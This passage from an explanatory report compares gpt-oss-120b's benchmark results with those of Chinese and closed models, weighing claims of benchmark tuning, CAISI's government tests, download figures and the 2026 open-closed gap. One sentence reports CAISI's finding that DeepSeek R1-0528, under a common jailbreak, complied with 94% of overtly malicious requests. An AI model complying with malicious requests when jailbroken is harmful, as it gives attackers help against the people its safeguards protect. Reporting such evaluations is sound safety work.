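| TaxEval (tax questions) | 41 of 96 |
| CorpFin (corporate finance) | 44 of 88 |
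| MMLU-Pro | 55 of 89 |
| Finance Agent | 30 of 36 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 36 of 43 |
| CaseLaw | 35 of 37 |
| SWE-bench | 56 of 58 |

Vals AI used Fireworks, one of the providers with the full 93.3% on AIME, and allowed up to 32,768 output tokens. It does not list the reasoning effort. The ranks are mixed evidence on whether OpenAI tuned the model to public tests. gpt-oss-120b is near the top in mathematics and in the middle on Vals AI's own tax and finance questions, which could suggest tuning. But it is third from last on SWE-bench, one of the best-known public benchmarks, and in the lower half on MMLU-Pro, also public, so any tuning to public tests in general did not work well on these two.

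The ranks better fit the explanation that gpt-oss-120b is good at short, self-contained reasoning problems and weaker at tasks that need broad knowledge or many steps. The lists with fewer than 60 models probably also contain mostly recent ones, which would push a model from August 2025 towards the bottom.

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) has a similar result from CORE-Bench Hard, in which a model has to reproduce a scientific paper's findings from the code its authors published. The leaderboard's page *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)* lists the model as solving 11.1% of the tasks with an agent program built for this benchmark and 8.9% with a general-purpose one. These scores are poor, but they come from a single benchmark, and the page does not specify the effort level. They are evidence of weakness on long tasks but provide little evidence about tuning.

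In *Test GPT-OSS-120B on livecodebench*, a programmer on OpenAI's forum reported much lower scores than the published ones. The programmer ran the model three times on each of 315 LiveCodeBench questions, with settings meant to match Artificial Analysis's. At high effort the model scored 61%, compared with 87.8% in Artificial Analysis's test, and a second attempt with different sampling settings reached only 62%. But the programmer measured a higher score at medium effort, 69%, whereas OpenAI found large gains from more effort on every coding test it reported. The programmer's high-effort score was even below the 70.1% that Artificial Analysis measured at low effort. This looks more like a fault in the set-up, perhaps in how the test program extracted the answers, than an inflated public score. Vals AI's ranking of the model as 21st out of 98 on the same benchmark also supports this.

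The least favorable academic evaluation is *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared eight open models on ten benchmarks. It ranked gpt-oss-120b last, with an average of 64.8, behind even gpt-oss-20b at 67.7. On MMLU, it reported a score of 66% for gpt-oss-120b, compared with OpenAI's 90%.

The testers' settings probably explain much of this. They limited answers to 2,000 tokens, with adjustments for some tasks, although gpt-oss can need ten times as many for a hard problem. They also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words. This can damage a chain of thought, which has to repeat names and numbers constantly. They do not report which reasoning effort they used, and the gpt-oss answers averaged only about 200 tokens. The clearest sign of a problem is the model's score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam with four options per question. gpt-oss-120b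 got 20%, less than the 25% expected from guessing, while OpenAI had measured an average of 81.3% on multiple-choice questions in 14 languages.

The paper's summary table is also hard to use, because Bi and colleagues averaged their own measurements with published ones. They report 84% for gpt-oss-120b on FinQA, a test of financial reasoning, in the text but 65% in the table. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scores higher on all ten benchmarks in the table, but in the text gpt-oss-120b scores higher on several, including programming (87% against 73%). The paper is weak evidence that gpt-oss-20b is the better model, and even weaker evidence that OpenAI tuned either model to benchmarks.

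The later versions of the Intelligence Index are a better check for tuning to the tests, because Artificial Analysis added several tests that appeared only after OpenAI had released the weights. If tuning to the old tests had been the main reason for gpt-oss-120b's first place in August 2025, its lead should have shrunk to little or nothing on the new ones. On version 4.0, it led the predecessor of Nemotron 3 Super by 14 points, 33 to 19. Version 4.0 still contained some of the older tests, so this result does not rule out a smaller effect from tuning.

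## How it compared with Chinese open models

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the strongest open-weights models came from China. OpenAI's model card compares it with them only in the tests of biological risk, where the company wanted to know whether gpt-oss-120b would give an attacker a better tool than the open models already available. OpenAI started with R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, and added Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 when they were released partway through the work.

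The five tests covered tasks such as working out what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. gpt-oss-120b came first among the open models on some of them, but no open model led consistently. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

The test conditions favoured gpt-oss. On the long-form questions about creating a biological threat, gpt-oss-120b could use a browser, and OpenAI had also trained some versions further to bring out dangerous abilities. The Chinese models had neither advantage but still kept up, which strengthens OpenAI's safety conclusion. However, the unequal conditions make the tests a poor guide to which model knows more biology.

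### Ability and size in August 2025

Artificial Analysis supplied the general comparison with its Intelligence Index:

| Model | Index score | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B 2507 | 64 | 235 | 22 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 59 | 671 | 37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | 117 | 5.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48 | 20.9 | 3.6 |

Qwen3 was clearly the most capable of the three models. gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek R1-0528 were practically equal, since a one-point difference in this kind of average means little.

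The order changes when the models are compared by how much computation they need. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, which comes to about 10 billion for gpt-oss-120b, 44 billion for Qwen3 and 74 billion for R1-0528. For an answer of the same length, Qwen3 therefore needs 4.3 times as much computation as gpt-oss-120b, and R1-0528 7.3 times as much. Answers differ in length, but gpt-oss-120b also used relatively few tokens, writing fewer on the index than Kimi K2, which does not reason before answering.

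The difference in memory is just as large. DeepSeek published R1-0528 at 8 bits per parameter, so its weights take up about 671 billion bytes, ten times as much as those of gpt-oss-120b, and need at least nine 80 GB chips. Some of gpt-oss-120b's advantage comes from the four-bit format OpenAI chose, and others can compress the Chinese models the same way, perhaps with some loss of quality. At 4.25 bits per parameter, Qwen3 would still take up about 125 billion bytes and R1-0528 about 356 billion, both too much for a single 80 GB chip.

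Dividing index points by billions of active parameters nearly always favours the smallest model, because scores rise much more slowly than size. The ratio is 11.4 for gpt-oss-120b, 2.9 for Qwen3 and 1.6 for R1-0528, but gpt-oss-20b has the highest, 13.3, although it scores ten points lower than gpt-oss-120b on the index.

Comparing the models within a fixed budget is more useful. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b was the best model for someone with a single 80 GB chip, but a company with many chips and hard problems to solve had good reason to choose Qwen3.

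### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing body, within the standards institute NIST. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss has open weights. In December CAISI added Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model Moonshot released on 6 November.

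The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. The last column shows the higher of the GPT-5 and Opus 4 scores. CVE-Bench and Cybench test hacking skills, MMMLU is MMLU in 14 languages, and SMT 2025 and OTIS-AIME 2025 consist of competition mathematics.

| Test | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Best closed US model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 66.7 |
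| Cybench | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| MMMLU | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| GPQA | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 |

gpt-oss did better than DeepSeek V3.1 on both hacking tests and worse on the other six. Its largest deficit was 12.2 points in software engineering. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on everything except Cybench. CAISI considered it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on V3.1.

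Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, presented the September results very differently. "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," he said in the announcement. His claim rests mainly on closed models, because CAISI compared the best American model with the best DeepSeek model, and the best American model in every row of the table is GPT-5 or Opus 4. Their lead over V3.1 ranged from about 30 points on the hacking tests to 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro.

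CAISI also reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, but Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini, whose weights are also not public. CAISI's scores therefore do not support the word "dominates" for open models.

CAISI also found that, with a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The summary gives only one figure for all the American models, so gpt-oss's own rate could be higher or lower.

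### Why CAISI's scores for gpt-oss are so low

CAISI's figures are far below the ones OpenAI had published for gpt-oss-120b at high effort. Both of CAISI's summaries call the model simply "gpt-oss", with no size or reasoning effort. The scores themselves offer some clues:

| Test | CAISI | OpenAI: 120b, low | 120b, medium | 120b, high | 20b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 71.2 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 71.5 |
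| MMMLU | 77.7 | 74.1 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 75.7 |
| AIME-style mathematics | 72.9 | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.6 | 47.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 | 60.7 |

(For mathematics, CAISI used OTIS-AIME 2025, a practice paper, while OpenAI's figures are for the real AIME 2025 without tools.)

gpt-oss-20b at high effort would explain the GPQA score almost exactly, but it is much too good at mathematics. The best match is gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, which is also the setting the model falls back on when the user does not choose one. CAISI's scores are within two points of OpenAI's medium-effort results on GPQA and MMMLU. They are seven points lower in mathematics, where the questions were different. So CAISI probably tested the larger model at medium effort, but this is an inference from a few numbers.

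A general fault in CAISI's testing is less likely. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, compared CAISI's DeepSeek results with the company's own and found them close on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE. If CAISI could reproduce DeepSeek's GPQA score but came out nine points below OpenAI's, the cause probably lies in how it ran gpt-oss. A bad inference provider is an unlikely culprit, because Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the weights locally. (That can only apply to the open models.)

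The software engineering score needs another explanation, because CAISI's 42.6% is lower than OpenAI's result for gpt-oss-120b even at low effort. Lambert and Brand blame a weak harness, or scaffold, which they argue also made DeepSeek's models look worse than they are. In its May 2026 evaluation of a later DeepSeek model, CAISI acknowledged that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers' and named the system prompt, the harness and the token limit as likely reasons.

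At high effort, gpt-oss-120b might well have caught up with DeepSeek V3.1 on GPQA, since OpenAI's 80.1% is slightly above the 79.3% CAISI measured for V3.1. On MMMLU it would still have been about a point behind. The software engineering gap is harder to correct for, because the harness lowered both models' scores and nobody knows which one it affected more. Allowing for these problems, CAISI's results are consistent with the near-tie Artificial Analysis had found between gpt-oss-120b and R1-0528. They do not put gpt-oss-120b ahead of the best Chinese models, and Kimi K2 Thinking's GPQA score of 83.8% is higher than any GPQA score OpenAI reported for gpt-oss-120b.

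### Downloads and use

Many people downloaded gpt-oss even though it was behind on tests. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking's downloads one month after release were less than 5% of gpt-oss's and 10% of DeepSeek R1's at the same age. The counts are from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They imply that gpt-oss had at least about twice as many downloads in its first month as R1.

Size is probably a large part of the reason. Lambert and Brand counted 5.6 million downloads of gpt-oss-20b and 3.2 million of gpt-oss-120b in the month before mid-October 2025, so nearly two thirds were of the smaller model, which runs on a good laptop. Moonshot's K2 models have about a trillion parameters, and few people own hardware that could hold one. Lambert and Brand also heard very good reports from users, after early trouble with the new four-bit format and the model's complicated way of calling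 tools.

Download counts are a rough measure of use, because one person may download a model many times and a company may download it once and serve it to millions. Lambert and Brand found models with sudden jumps of more than 10 million downloads, which they filtered out. They also excluded compressed versions. They pointed out that OpenAI came first in CAISI's chart of total downloads only because the chart included GPT-2.

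Figures for hosted use favour DeepSeek. Ticong reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many inference providers. This was about 25% more than "the U.S. open-weight baseline model" received in its first month, which implies about 78 million queries for that model. The baseline was presumably gpt-oss, the only open American model in the evaluation. gpt-oss therefore lost its advantage over a much larger rival when people did not have to run the model themselves.

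### The gap in 2026

By the spring of 2026, gpt-oss-120b was far behind the best Chinese open models. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported on 30 April that the ten highest-scoring open models all came from Chinese laboratories. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and a model from Xiaomi shared first place with 54 points, compared with 33 for gpt-oss-120b. The leading closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had 60. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, six times as many active parameters as gpt-oss-120b, so it still could not run on a single chip.

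How far Chinese models were behind closed ones depends on the tests. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it found the model about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Some of CAISI's tests are not public. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier.

CAISI rated the models on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

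Later estimates of the lag are mostly shorter. In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. The research group Epoch AI used its own index of many benchmarks and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a figure of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. These groups used different tests and models, so the figures do not show that the gap shrank over the year.

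*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the lag between open and closed models. Raschka took scores from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time, and found when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November, but the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had come out in those 29 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the real lag longer.

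Chinese developers have also caught up in gpt-oss-120b's strongest area, ability for a given amount of computation. As of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has only 6 billion active parameters, close to gpt-oss-120b's 5.1 billion. It scored 320 on the Progress Index, against 341 (337 in Raschka's later figures) for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 104 billion active parameters and 2.8 trillion in total. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 180 billion parameters in total, which would need about 96 GB even at 4.25 bits each, so it is still too big for one 80 GB chip.

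OpenAI does not seem to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. *Open Language Models*, an October Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), includes a timeline of important open models in which gpt-oss is OpenAI's only entry and every later model is Chinese. OpenAI was still using gpt-oss-120b in August 2026, when it published speed measurements for its own AI chip in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.
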